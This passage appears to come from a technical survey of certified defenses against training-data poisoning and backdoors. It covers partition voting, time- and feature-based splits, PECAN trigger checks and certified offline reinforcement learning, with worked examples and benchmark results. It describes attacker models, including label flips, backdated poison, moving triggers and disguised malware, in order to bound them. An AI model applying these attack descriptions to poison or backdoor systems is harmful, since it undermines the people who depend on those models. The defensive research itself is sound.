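EnsembleCert's results go against the usual advice to use many partitions. With kernel regression on CIFAR-10, at λ = 100, its median radius is 219 flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. A black-box certificate for 10 models cannot exceed 5 flips. On MNIST, at λ = 0.1, EnsembleCert's median is 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. With the support vector machine on CIFAR-10, the median hardly changes as the number of partitions grows, until the white-box and black-box radii coincide.

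Single networks did better still. On CIFAR-10, one support vector machine trained on all the data certified some of its predictions against up to 1,000 flips, 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's ensembles certified nothing beyond 500 flips. On the 1s and 7s, a single regression model had a certified accuracy of about 80% at the attack size where the best ensemble, with 10 partitions, fell to zero. The smoothed linear classifiers of Rosenfeld and colleagues also did better alone than in an ensemble. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning*, a poster on the same work, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) ask whether partitioning limits robustness.

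For these learners, partitioning probably reduces the number of label flips an attacker needs. The strongly regularized machine is already a vote in which every training label counts in proportion to its image's similarity to the test image. Suppose 50,000 training images are all equally similar to a test image, 80% of them have the right label, and the rest share one wrong label. The right class leads by 30,000 votes, so an attacker needs about 15,000 flips. If the images are divided among 10 models with the same 80–20 split in each, changing one model's prediction takes about 1,500 flips. The attacker needs to change only five or six of the ten, for a total of 7,500 to 9,000 flips. With 1,000 models, each takes about 15 flips and about 500 have to change, which again comes to about 7,500.

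Partitioning thus halves the radius in this example, and the number of partitions barely matters, similar to the results for the support vector machine. An election decided by districts has the same weakness, because a candidate can win with half the districts and no votes elsewhere. With only one label per model, the vote becomes a direct count again and the radius returns to 15,000. The near-perfect certificate for 1s and 7s came from such an ensemble, so heavy partitioning isn't always harmful.

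Partitioning helps learners that don't already average over many labels. A single flipped label can change the prediction of a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image, however much data it has, and a vote among 1,000 such classifiers is far safer. Kernel regression behaves similarly when its regularization is weak. At λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median radius grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions, and EnsembleCert gained little over the black-box certificate. The trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5.

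The claim that defenders don't need many partitions is therefore too strong, even for label flips. The comparison between 219 and 173 uses the same learner for both, and this learner suits small numbers of partitions. SS-DPA with 1,000 partitions has a median of 392 on the same dataset, without any white-box information. Both methods train what is effectively a linear classifier on the same SimCLR features, so at 1,000 partitions, the ensemble with a median of 173 differs from SS-DPA's mainly in how it trains that last layer. The strong regularization probably explains much of the lost robustness, since a model with only 50 labels may need to fit them more closely.

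The figures also use different definitions of the median. Levine and Feizi use the whole test set, as is usual, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only correctly classified images, though the poster defines the median over all test images. Leaving out misclassified images can raise the median but not lower it, so the 219 would be the same or lower under Levine and Feizi's definition. Counting only correctly classified images also hides any loss of accuracy from regularization. If one classifier is right on 90% of the images and another on 60%, and each certifies half of its correct predictions against 200 flips, both have a median of 200, but their certified accuracies at 200 flips are 45% and 30%.

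A small ensemble doesn't necessarily take less compute either. EnsembleCert takes about 5 seconds per test image on CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions and almost 2 minutes with 500, while SS-DPA only has to count votes. With 50 partitions, 10,000 images would take EnsembleCert about 14 hours. SS-DPA's 1,000 linear classifiers take about 0.33 minutes each to train, or 5.5 hours in total, and only need to be trained once.

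The strongest evidence against partitioning is that the single support vector machine certifies some predictions against attacks too large for SS-DPA. For smaller attacks, SS-DPA is still strong, and EnsembleCert's best ensembles don't reach its 392. A defender who fears a few hundred flips should probably use SS-DPA, and one who fears a thousand should consider a single, strongly regularized model.

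### Networks of ordinary width

ScaLabelCert is exact only for infinitely wide networks. According to the theory, the output of a network whose narrowest layer has width *w* very probably differs from the kernel classifier's by at most a constant times ln(*w*)/√*w*. Increasing the width from 1,000 to a million reduces this bound only by a factor of about 16, and a defender would need to know the constant to turn the bound into a certificate. The simplest solution is to deploy the kernel classifier itself, for which the certificate is exact.

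For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a method by Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. It follows the training of one network and tracks a range for each parameter that contains every value an attacker could cause. At each step, it does the following:

1. Bound how much each example could push each parameter, for every network within the current ranges.
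2. Assume that the attacker has poisoned the examples in the batch that do the most damage, up to the budget.
3. Widen each parameter's range accordingly and continue with the next batch.

After training, the method bounds the network's scores for a test input over all the parameter ranges. If the winning class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, the method certifies the prediction. With the simplest bounds, the method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

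The ranges grow quickly because the method picks the worst examples separately for each parameter, which no real attacker could do. Label flips are especially hard to bound. On a toy two-class problem, 5 flipped labels widened the ranges about as much as 200 slightly altered inputs. The bounds are also loose for the usual loss function with more than two classes, and they weaken as networks get deeper. The budget applies to each batch, not the whole dataset, so the method also guards against attackers with many times the stated budget, which makes its certificates smaller than they need to be.

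The method works best in narrow settings. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a network that sorts eye scans into normal and abnormal, using batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch came from a new type of abnormality, whose labels the attacker could flip. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could flip about 600 labels per batch, a fifth of those from the new type. On MNIST with all ten digits, their certificates beat the smoothing defense only for small numbers of flips and never beat SS-DPA with 3,000 models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that ScaLabelCert did better than this method on CIFAR-10, whatever limit they set on the size of each example's gradient.

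The method can still improve a vote's certificate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues trained a linear layer on each partition of CIFAR-10 and ran the certificate with larger and larger budgets until it failed. The budget at which it failed is one more than the number of flips known not to change the model's prediction. It doesn't distinguish between target classes, so they used it as a lower bound on the flips needed to change the prediction to any other class. With these bounds, EnsembleCert certified substantially more than the black-box certificate for the same models. The black-box certificate was a weak baseline, though, because repeating the method's certificate at every budget was so slow that they tried only a few partitions, and any black-box radius is small with so few.

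EnsembleCert could in principle cover attacks other than label flips, since its knapsack step works for any kind of poison if the defender knows how much of it each model can withstand. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) provides white-box certificates for wide networks when the attacker alters the inputs. The method of Sosnin and colleagues handles inserted and removed examples as well as altered inputs, if training limits the size of each example's gradient. Mohgaonkar and colleagues consider efficient white-box certificates for altered inputs an open problem.

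## Splitting by time or by feature instead of by hash

Almost every certificate so far counts poisoned examples, because a hash or a random draw distributes the training set among the models one example at a time. This limits the damage from an attacker who can corrupt only a few examples, but it gives no guarantee against a spammer who sends a million messages in a week, since some of them land in every partition. If the defender instead trains each model on a different month's mail, those messages reach only one model, or two if the week spans two months.

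The vote and most of the arithmetic stay the same whichever way the data is split, so the choice of split determines which attackers the defense can limit. A good split makes it hard for the attacker to reach many partitions. Defenses for federated learning, for example, often split by participant, which limits an attacker with few accounts no matter how much each account submits.

| Split | What each model learns from | Attacker it contains | Attacker who gets past it |
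|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | A share of the examples | Can corrupt few examples | Can corrupt many examples |
| Time | All examples from one period | Is active for a short period, with any number of examples | Adds a little poison in every period |
| Feature | A few input columns of every example | Controls few columns, in any number of examples and in the test input | Can change labels or many columns |

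### Measuring an attack in months

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, NeurIPS 2023) introduced the time split. It argues that the number of poisoned examples is a poor measure of an attacker's effort when posting one more is almost effortless. In its threat model, every training example has a birth date, the time when it became available for collection. This could be the creation time in a company's records, the upload date on a website or the date the defender first saw the example.

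The attacker may insert and remove any number of examples but can't set birth dates directly. Every example that the attacker inserts or removes therefore has a date from the time of the attack. Two numbers measure the attack:

- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection.
- Duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

Both counts include the first and last periods. If an attacker poisons data from August to October and collection ends in December, the earliness is five months and the duration is three.

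Limiting earliness makes sense when the attacker learned of the system recently and may still be active, while limiting duration fits an attacker who had access for a while at some unknown time, for instance through a stolen account. An attack that began five months ago can't have lasted longer than five months, so a prediction that withstands every attack up to a given duration also withstands every attack up to the same earliness.

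### Temporal aggregation

Wang and Feizi designed their defense, temporal aggregation, for services that keep collecting data and update their models regularly. It works as follows:

1. At the end of each period, such as a month, train one new model on the data from the latest *c* periods.
2. Keep the models from earlier periods as they are.
3. Classify each input by a plurality vote of the latest k models.

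When the next model is ready, it replaces the oldest one in the vote. With *c* = 1, the k models learn from k disjoint partitions. A trusted date is a valid way to assign examples to partitions because it doesn't depend on any other example. Training has to be repeatable, as in deep partition aggregation (DPA).

Suppose the attack began T periods before the end of collection. Only the newest T models can contain poison, whatever *c* is, because the data for every older model came in before the attack. At worst, all T of them now vote for the same rival class. Let *w* and *v* be the votes that the other k − T models cast for the winner and the rival, and let *t* stand for the tie-break as before. The prediction is safe if, for every rival,

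*w* ≥ *v* + T + *t*.

The number of poisoned examples doesn't appear in the condition because the proof already assumes the attacker controls the votes of all T models. The attacker could replace every example from those months or add ten times as many without gaining any more votes.

This attacker is weaker in one respect than the attacker in DPA, who can choose partitions whose models all vote for the winner. An attacker who can corrupt only the newest T models gains nothing from those that already vote for the rival, so the certified earliness can exceed half the winner's lead.

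An attack of duration T poisons at most T consecutive periods. Since each model covers *c* periods, the attack can reach up to T + *c* − 1 consecutive models. The attack can start at any time, so for every run of that length, the defender gives all the run's votes to the rival and checks that the winner stays ahead. The published theorem also includes runs that extend past the newest model and subtracts votes for models that don't exist, so its certificate is valid but can be smaller than necessary.

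### Twelve monthly models

Suppose a news site has trained one model on each month of last year's headlines, and in January it uses all twelve models to choose a section for a new headline. The February and September models vote for world news, the November model votes for travel, and the other nine vote for politics, which also wins ties. The table shows what happens if the attacker changes every vote they can to world news.

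| Attack | Models the attacker controls | Politics | World news | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began in August | August to December | 6 | 6 | Politics, on the tie-break |
| Began in July | July to December | 5 | 7 | World news |
| Lasted from March to May | Those three | 6 | 5 | Politics |
| Lasted from March to June | Those four | 5 | 6 | World news |

The certified earliness is five months. The certified duration is three months, because the models from March to August all voted for politics and poisoning any other three consecutive months can do no more damage than poisoning March to May. Poisoning the recent months helps an attacker less, because two of the five models from August to December had already voted for something else.

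If each model had learned from two months of headlines and the votes were the same, the certified duration would fall to two months, because a three-month attack would affect four models. The certified earliness would still be five.

### Headlines from 71 months

To test the defense, Wang and Feizi built a benchmark from 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published in 41 categories between February 2012 and December 2017. It simulates a service that updates its model every month. The test set contains the 91,329 headlines from February 2015 on, and each month's headlines are classified by models trained only on earlier months. The score is the share of test headlines that the vote classifies correctly and certifies against an attack of a given earliness or duration.

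The base models are linear classifiers on features from RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. The table shows how accurate a single model is when it trains on the latest 1, 3, 6 or 12 months of data.

| Category | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.09% | 53.77% | 53.47% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 46.59% | 36.79% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 57.52% | 55.36% | 53.96% |
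| Travel | 52.30% | 56.65% | 59.46% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 49.30% | 51.68% | 57.28% |

Training on twelve times as much data makes the average model slightly worse. The extra headlines improve accuracy in the travel and college categories, but the older ones reduce it in politics and world news. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, splitting the data lowers accuracy a lot because every image is equally relevant.

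Wang and Feizi report that a vote among 24 models, each trained on one month of headlines, certifies a sizable share of the test headlines, relative to the 54.09% baseline, against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. No ensemble of 24 models can certify more than 12 months. At an average of 2,703 headlines a month, eight months amount to about 21,600 headlines, a third of the ensemble's training data.

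Raising *k* from 6 to 24 greatly increased robustness and lowered accuracy only mildly. Raising *c* from 1 to 12 lowered accuracy a little and made it much harder to certify robustness against attacks of limited duration, so on this dataset there was no reason to train a model on more than one month of data. The extra computation is small because the service would have trained a new model each month anyway. At prediction time, RoBERTa processes each headline once and the 24 linear classifiers share its output.

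All the models depend on RoBERTa, which was released in 2019, after the last headline in the benchmark. As with the pre-trained features discussed earlier, the guarantee assumes that nobody poisoned the text RoBERTa was pre-trained on.

### When the dates are wrong or the attacker is patient

HuffPost's dates are relatively easy to trust because a contributor can submit a headline but can't backdate it. On many other websites, authors can choose the date shown on a page or edit an old page without changing its date. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can also put new content at an old address. The safest date is when the defender first collected the example, provided the defender stored a copy then. But a defender who collects the whole dataset at once has only one such date, so voting over 24 months takes two years of collection.

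With *c* = 1, each backdated example reaches only one model, so the DPA certificate still applies to the number of poisoned examples. With the twelve monthly models, any three poisoned examples leave the prediction unchanged, whatever their dates. But an attacker who can backdate freely can put poison in every month.

Under the threat model, the attacker also can't remove examples older than the attack. An intruder who deletes January's records in December counts as having been active since January. Keeping the finished models helps, because tampering with old records can't affect a model already trained on them unless the defender retrains it.

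Old models can be a problem even without an attack, because a new category can get votes only from models trained after it appeared. If HuffPost had introduced a section ten months ago, the section could get at most ten of the 24 votes. The other 14 would go to other sections, so at least one rival would have a vote, and the certified earliness could be no more than four months. The vote responds to real changes as slowly as to poisoned data, so a defender who wants protection against attacks of up to a year has to accept slow adaptation.

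An attacker who stays active at a low rate exposes a more serious gap. Thirteen poisoned headlines, one in each of 13 months, are enough in principle to overturn a unanimous vote of 24 models. One headline among 2,700 would rarely change a model's vote, but the certificate must hold even when it does. DPA with a few hundred partitions would easily certify predictions against 13 poisoned examples if its models were accurate enough.

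A defender could combine the two splits by hashing each month's headlines into ten partitions, which gives 240 models. An attacker active for T months would control 10T of them, and one with r poisoned examples would control at most r. Each model would learn 41 categories from about 270 headlines.

### Giving each model different input features

An attacker may also be able to alter part of every example. Suppose a forecasting service learns from a network of weather sensors, and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker can change one column in every training row and the same column in every new input. DPA can't defend against this, because every partition contains poisoned rows and DPA assumes that the test input is clean.

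For this case, Hammoudeh and Lowd, in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, propose feature partition aggregation. The "ℓ0" in the title refers to attacks measured by how many features they change, not by how much they change them. The defender does the following:

1. Divide the input features, such as the columns of a table or the pixels of an image, into k disjoint groups.
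2. Train one model on each group, using those features from every training example and all the labels.
3. Show each model only its own features of the test input, and let the k models vote.

Each feature belongs to only one group, so an attacker who controls it can influence only one model, whether in training, at prediction time or both. With a plurality vote, the DPA formula gives the certified radius, now counted in features. A feature that the attacker changes in both the training data and the test input counts once. The certificate therefore covers poisoning, edits to the test input, and backdoors that combine the two.

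Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with an improved version of the certificate for randomized ablation, the earlier defense from which Levine and Feizi derived DPA. Randomized ablation classifies up to 100,000 partly blanked copies of each input and certifies only against edits to the test input. Weather and Ames are tables used to predict temperatures and house prices. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true value for Weather or within 15% for Ames.

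| Dataset | Features | Median radius, feature partitions | Clean accuracy | Median radius, randomized ablation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 784 | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 93.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 75.2% |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 67.2% |

At settings that gave the same median radius, feature partitioning had higher clean accuracy than randomized ablation on all four datasets, for instance 75.0% against 64.7% on CIFAR-10. It certified a CIFAR-10 prediction in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 5.4 seconds, because each of its 115 models processes the input only once.

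With 115 models, each one uses about nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. A vote of such models can reach 62% partly because neighbouring pixels contain similar information. Spacing each model's pixels evenly over the image gave up to 15.6 percentage points more certified accuracy than choosing them at random. For tables, where column order has no meaning, neither method was consistently better.

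With 180 models and run-off election, the defense correctly certified about 41% of CIFAR-10 test images against changes to any 25 pixel positions. The attacker may change those positions in the test image and in all 50,000 training images (1.25 million training pixels). Defenses built only for altered patches in test images certify more when the patch has the expected shape. For example, (de)randomized smoothing certified 72.68% of images against the 24-pixel rectangle it handled best but 0% against the one it handled worst. The vote over features certified 41.60% against every 24-pixel rectangle.

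### Flipped labels and moving triggers

All the models share the same labels, so a single flipped label could in principle change every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest also assigning each training example to one model, so that each model sees only its own columns of its own rows. With 100 models, each would learn from one ten-thousandth of the table. They also describe a milder version that, like SS-DPA, divides only the labels, so each model still sees its columns for all rows. The radius then limits the total number of altered features and flipped labels.

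The formal version of this fix lets the assignment depend on the example's features and label, which breaks the guarantee because an attacker who alters one column in every row could move rows between many models at once. Assigning examples by row number would avoid this, since the attacker in this threat model can't insert or remove rows.

The radius counts pixel positions over the whole dataset, so a backdoor trigger that moves from image to image can quickly exceed it. A 4-by-4-pixel patch covers 16 positions, but nine such patches in different places can cover 144. An MNIST ensemble of 56 models can't certify more than 28 positions.

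### Checking each vote for triggers

Splitting by hash can also cover backdoors if the defender checks every model's vote against possible triggers. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, train one network on each partition, as in DPA. For each test input, they then use an existing method to try to prove that no trigger up to a given size changes that network's answer. A network abstains if the proof fails. At worst, the trigger turns every abstaining network into a vote for the rival, and each poisoned training example then costs the winner two votes of its lead. If *w* and *v* now count only proven votes and *u* networks abstain, the radius is

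⌊(*w* − *v* − *u* − *t*) / 2⌋.

The defender has to take the smallest radius over all rival classes. The published formula uses only the class with the second-most votes, which can give too large a radius. Suppose 25 networks vote 14 for cat, 6 for dog and 5 for deer, and only the 6 dog votes lack a proof. The published formula compares cat with dog and gives a radius of 4. But a trigger could turn the 6 dog votes into deer votes, and two poisoned examples could move two more votes from cat to deer. Deer would then win 13 to 12, so the correct radius is 1.

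Zhang and colleagues found that PECAN certified far more predictions than *BagFlip*, their earlier defense against backdoors, when the trigger could change one feature. BagFlip adds random noise to the training data and trains on random subsamples. Proving PECAN's votes takes a lot of computation for larger networks, and certifying one input with a hundred ResNets on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, takes 42 minutes.

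They also tested real attacks, including one on EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training examples. The attacker altered up to three features in 0.1% of the training examples, then disguised malware by altering the same features. Each certified defense gave an answer only if its certificate covered the attack.

| Defense | Disguised malware wrongly passed as harmless | Disguised malware caught | No answer | Accuracy on clean test data |
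|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.16% | 32.84% | 0% | 98.37% |
| DPA | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% | 79.06% |
| PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 42.44% |
| Feature partitions | 0.72% | 34.28% | 65.00% | 76.41% |

Feature partitions do better here because the attacker changed hundreds of examples but only three features. Altering 600 examples counts as 1,200 insertions and removals, so PECAN abstains unless the top class leads by 2,400 votes among its 3,000 networks, and every abstention counts against it.

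In a test on two classes of CIFAR-10 with a larger trigger, an 8-by-8 patch, the feature split gave no answer for any image. Each of its 256 models received only four pixels. PECAN classified 22.86% of the images with triggers correctly, got 0.87% wrong and gave no answer for the rest.

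## Offline reinforcement learning

A defender can also split the data by whole recordings. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose a sequence of actions that earns as much total reward as possible. At each step the agent observes a state, such as a frame of a video game, picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy without practising, from recordings of the states, actions and rewards in earlier runs, called trajectories. This suits medicine and driving, where trial and error could hurt people, but the developer has to trust whoever made the recordings. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports that poisoning 1% of a dataset can cut an agent's performance by 90%.

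A policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions is a classifier of states, so deep partition aggregation (DPA) could certify each action separately. But unlike a classifier's predictions, an agent's actions affect its next input. Suppose that in a run of 1,000 steps the certified radius is 10 or more at every step except one, where it is 2. Three poisoned trajectories might change that one action and send the agent into a state that the clean run never reached. The certificates for the later steps are still valid, but they apply to states the agent may no longer reach.

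If the attack is within the certified radius of every action in the run, and the environment responds as before, the run stays the same. The smallest of these radii therefore limits the guarantee for the run. This guarantee can be too pessimistic because a changed action may not reduce the total reward, so a defender also wants a lower bound on that reward.

### Hashing whole trajectories

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides both guarantees. Its defense hashes each trajectory to one of k partitions, trains a base policy on each partition, and lets the k policies vote on every action. For video games, the hash is the sum of all pixel values in the trajectory's frames.

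The attacker may replace a trajectory with anything. If the defender hashed single steps instead of whole trajectories, one corrupted trajectory of 1,000 steps could reach all 50 partitions. As in DPA, the radius bounds the number of trajectories in the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned datasets.

### Three ways to count the votes

The simplest rule takes a plurality vote at each step, and the DPA formula gives the action's radius. The other two rules also count votes from recent steps, because Wu and colleagues expected good actions to change little from one step to the next. For example, an agent crossing a road mostly keeps walking. Votes from earlier steps can then support the right action when the policies disagree.

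With a fixed window of W steps, the agent adds up the votes from the current step and the W − 1 before it. A poisoned trajectory can change all W votes of one policy. If policy *i* cast *a*ᵢ of its votes for the chosen action and *b*ᵢ for a rival, the attacker can reduce the lead by at most

W + *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ.

The action is safe from r changes if, for every rival, the r largest of these numbers add up to no more than the action's lead over that rival, or the lead minus one if the rival wins ties. Finite aggregation uses the same arithmetic, but here no two policies share votes, so the result is exact.

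The third rule chooses the window at each step. For every length up to a maximum, the agent divides the top action's lead over the runner-up by the number of steps, then uses the window with the largest average lead. An attacker can change the winner within that window or cause a window with a different winner to have the largest average lead. The certificate uses the smaller of the two attack sizes, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that it is exact.

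The example used to compare the rules has six policies, two actions and eight steps. The actions are called "go" and "stop" here, and a tied vote selects "go". Three policies always vote to go, two vote to stop only at step 8, and the last votes to stop at steps 4, 6, 7 and 8.

| Rule at the eighth step | Votes for go and stop | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 3 and 3 | 0 |
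| Last 7 steps | 36 and 6 | 2 |
| Best window of up to 8 steps | 42 and 6, over all 8 steps | 1 |

With the seven-step window, "go" leads by 30 votes. Poisoning one of the three policies that always vote to go reduces that lead by 14, and poisoning two reduces it by 28, so "go" still wins by two votes. Under the third rule, if two poisoned policies now always vote to stop, "go" leads by 26 votes to 22 over eight steps, an average of half a vote per step. But "stop" leads by five votes to one at the eighth step alone, so the agent switches to a one-step window and stops.

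In this example, a larger radius isn't necessarily safer. If half of the policies vote to stop at the eighth step because a car has appeared, the agent still keeps walking under the seven-step window, and the certificate applies to the wrong action.

### A tree of possible runs

The defender bounds the total reward by working out every run that an attack of a given size could cause and taking the lowest reward among them. Suppose a delivery robot takes three steps, and nine policies vote at each step to go or wait. Going earns one point, unless a cart blocks the way and the robot hits it, which loses five points. Waiting earns nothing.

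| State | Vote | Poisoned trajectories needed to change the action |
|---|---|---|
| Start | go 8, wait 1 | 4 |
| After go | go 6, wait 3 | 2 |
| After go, go | go 7, wait 2 | 3 |
| After go, wait (a cart blocks the way) | wait 5, go 4 | 1 |

Without poison, the robot goes three times and earns 3 points. One poisoned trajectory can't change this, because the robot doesn't reach the only state where the vote is close enough for one to flip it. Two poisoned trajectories can make the robot wait at the second step. It then meets the cart, and the same two poisoned policies can make it drive on, for a total of −4. The guaranteed reward is therefore 3 points against one poisoned trajectory and −4 against two. If all nine policies had voted to wait for the cart, the guarantee against two would be 1 point.

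COPA-Search builds this tree gradually. It starts from the clean run and records, for each state, the size of the smallest attack that would allow another action. It then raises the attack size to the smallest recorded size, explores the new branches and repeats. If rewards can't be negative, it abandons any branch whose reward has already reached the lowest total found.

At each state, the search needs the set of actions an attacker could force. With three or more actions, comparing them in pairs can give too large a set. Suppose 50 policies vote 20 for left, 20 for right and 10 for staying put, which wins ties. With five poisoned policies, an attacker could tie staying with left or with right, but not with both at once, so pairwise comparison would wrongly include staying in the set. Seven poisoned policies are enough to force it, because staying then has 17 votes and the attacker needs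 to take only three each from left and right.

Wu and colleagues give an exact formula of this kind for the vote at each step. For the fixed window, they prove that finding the exact set is NP-complete, so they use a larger set that is quick to compute, which keeps the bound valid but may make it lower than necessary. For the chosen window, they leave open whether an efficient exact method exists.

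Even with exact sets, the bound on reward can be too low, because the search lets the attacker control different policies in different states. Suppose three policies vote at three successive states, and each is outvoted two to one at a different state. A single poisoned trajectory can change at most two of the three actions, but the search tree includes a run in which all three change. Collective certificates avoid the same problem for test sets.

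### Results on two games and a driving simulator

Wu and colleagues ran their tests on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and a simulated highway. In Freeway, the agent crosses a busy road, and in Breakout it moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. They trained the base policies with three algorithms. DQN trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action, while QR-DQN and C51 estimate the whole distribution of that reward.

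The table gives the average reward without poisoning for DQN with k = 50, with the average certified radius over all steps in brackets.

| Environment | One policy, all data | Vote at each step | Window of 4 steps | Chosen window, up to 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 (16.78) | 11.65 (17.16) | 11.90 (16.88) |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 (2.07) | 14.95 (1.92) | 45.00 (1.55) |
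| Highway | 28.90 | 29.05 (7.16) | 13.43 (6.27) | 22.51 (6.32) |

Window voting helped slightly on Freeway, where the agent moves forward most of the time, but the gains in reward were no larger than the usual variation between runs. On Breakout and Highway, windows lowered both the reward and the radius. With a vote at each step, the Highway agent changed its action on 55.5% of steps. A fixed window cut that to 26.1%, and the agent presumably reacted too slowly to traffic. Choosing the window instead of fixing it gave better reward but was often no more robust, probably because an attacker can also manipulate the choice.

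Raising k from 30 to 50 increased the average radius under the step-by-step vote from 9.90 to 16.78 on Freeway, from 1.08 to 2.07 on Breakout and from 4.38 to 7.16 on Highway. In each environment the radius stayed a nearly constant fraction of its maximum of k/2, and the reward didn't fall, which suggests the policies still had plenty of data. Freeway's 121,892 trajectories give each of 50 policies about 2,400, so a defender could probably raise k well beyond 50.

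Computation limits these defenses more in offline reinforcement learning than in image classification. On the Atari games, every base policy trained for 50 rounds of a million randomly drawn samples, however small its partition, so training k policies takes k times as much computation as training one. A Freeway run of up to 1,000 steps took 79 seconds with 50 policies and the chosen window, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy.

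The search for the lowest reward is even more limited, because the number of possible runs can grow exponentially with their length. Wu and colleagues therefore cut the runs to 400 steps on Freeway and 75 on Breakout, while full runs on Highway have only 30. At these lengths, a clean run with the step-by-step vote scores 4 points on Freeway and 2 on Breakout, which leaves little reward to certify. The two window rules consistently gave higher guaranteed rewards than the step-by-step vote on Freeway, but not in the other environments.

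The search also assumes a fixed starting state and a deterministic environment. Wu and colleagues suggest handling random environments by sampling the likely next states, which would make the guarantee probabilistic.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy instead of partitions and tree search. They train 50 policies with the noisy training Ma, Zhu and Hsu used for classifiers, so an attack of a given size can change the probability of any outcome by only a limited factor.

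Suppose rewards lie between 0 and *b*, and the average reward without poisoning is J. If the training satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε and δ for attacks of size r, the average reward after such an attack is at least

e^(−ε) · (J − *b*δ).

ε grows with r. Ignoring the small term *b*δ, the guarantee keeps at least half the reward as long as ε is below about 0.69. Liu and colleagues got larger certificates by using Rényi differential privacy, a variant that tracks the effect of many noisy updates more closely.

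They certify single actions much as bagging certifies classes, but use the privacy guarantee to bound how far an attack can shift each action's probability. The table compares this method, at noise levels that give similar rewards, with their own rerun of COPA, which uses 50 partitions and a vote at each step. All the policies use DQN.

| Game | Method | Average reward without poisoning | Average certified radius, trajectories |
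|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | none |
| Freeway | Differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | none |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

Differential privacy outperforms COPA by a wide margin on Freeway but only slightly on Breakout. With 50 partitions, COPA can't certify more than 25 changes, and the Freeway dataset in this test had only 976 trajectories, or about 20 per policy. Differential privacy doesn't have the 25-change limit because it doesn't divide the data among voting policies.

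Liu and colleagues also report that on Freeway their method certifies a loss of less than half the reward with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages aren't comparable because the datasets differ in size. The first is about 70 of 976 trajectories. The second would be less than a tenth of one trajectory in that dataset, so it must refer to the 121,892 trajectories that Wu and colleagues used, where it is about 10. Tolerating about 70 poisoned trajectories instead of 10 is still a large gain, and it applies to full-length games rather than runs cut to 400 steps.

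The reward guarantee applies only to the average over the random noise in training, so any single trained policy may do worse. The published bounds may also be too high, because Liu and colleagues estimated J by having each of 50 policies play ten games and treating the 500 scores as independent, even though games played by the same policy share its training noise. Their method subtracts about 9% of the maximum reward as a safety margin with 500 independent scores, but would subtract about 28% with only 50.

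Differential privacy also handles random environments and continuous actions, such as the force to apply to a joint, for which plurality voting needs some adaptation. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the noise added for privacy lowered the average reward from 96.47 to between 83.4 and 90.5.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* uses partition voting to certify models trained on people's preferences between answers. A later section describes this work.

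### Theorems about simplified environments

Other recent work proves general theorems instead of computing a radius for a trained policy. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies agents that learn from people's comparisons of recorded runs when an attacker can alter a fixed share of the comparisons. Its theorems assume that the environment has a linear structure and that the data include enough examples of good behaviour.

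Zhou et al. attack this kind of coverage by poisoning rare patterns of decisions. Partitioning makes rare behaviour harder to learn even without an attack. If only ten trajectories contain a manoeuvre, at most ten of 50 policies train on it, so the vote may never choose it, and the certificate will apply to whatever the agent does instead.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) considers an attacker who changes only the rewards to teach the agent a chosen policy. For linear environments, it gives an optimization problem whose solution shows whether the attacker can succeed with little tampering. In some environments no such attack exists, whatever defense the developer uses. When the researchers approximated realistic environments as linear, the calculation accurately predicted which attacks succeeded in the original environments.

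## Federated learning and recommender systems

COPA hashes whole trajectories because whoever supplies a trajectory controls all of it. Users likewise control all the data they supply to a system that learns from them. One fake account on a film site can rate every film, and one hijacked phone can corrupt all the data it holds. A few such attackers can poison more examples than a per-example certificate covers, so the defenses in this section group or sample users instead of examples, and they certify how many malicious users a model can tolerate.

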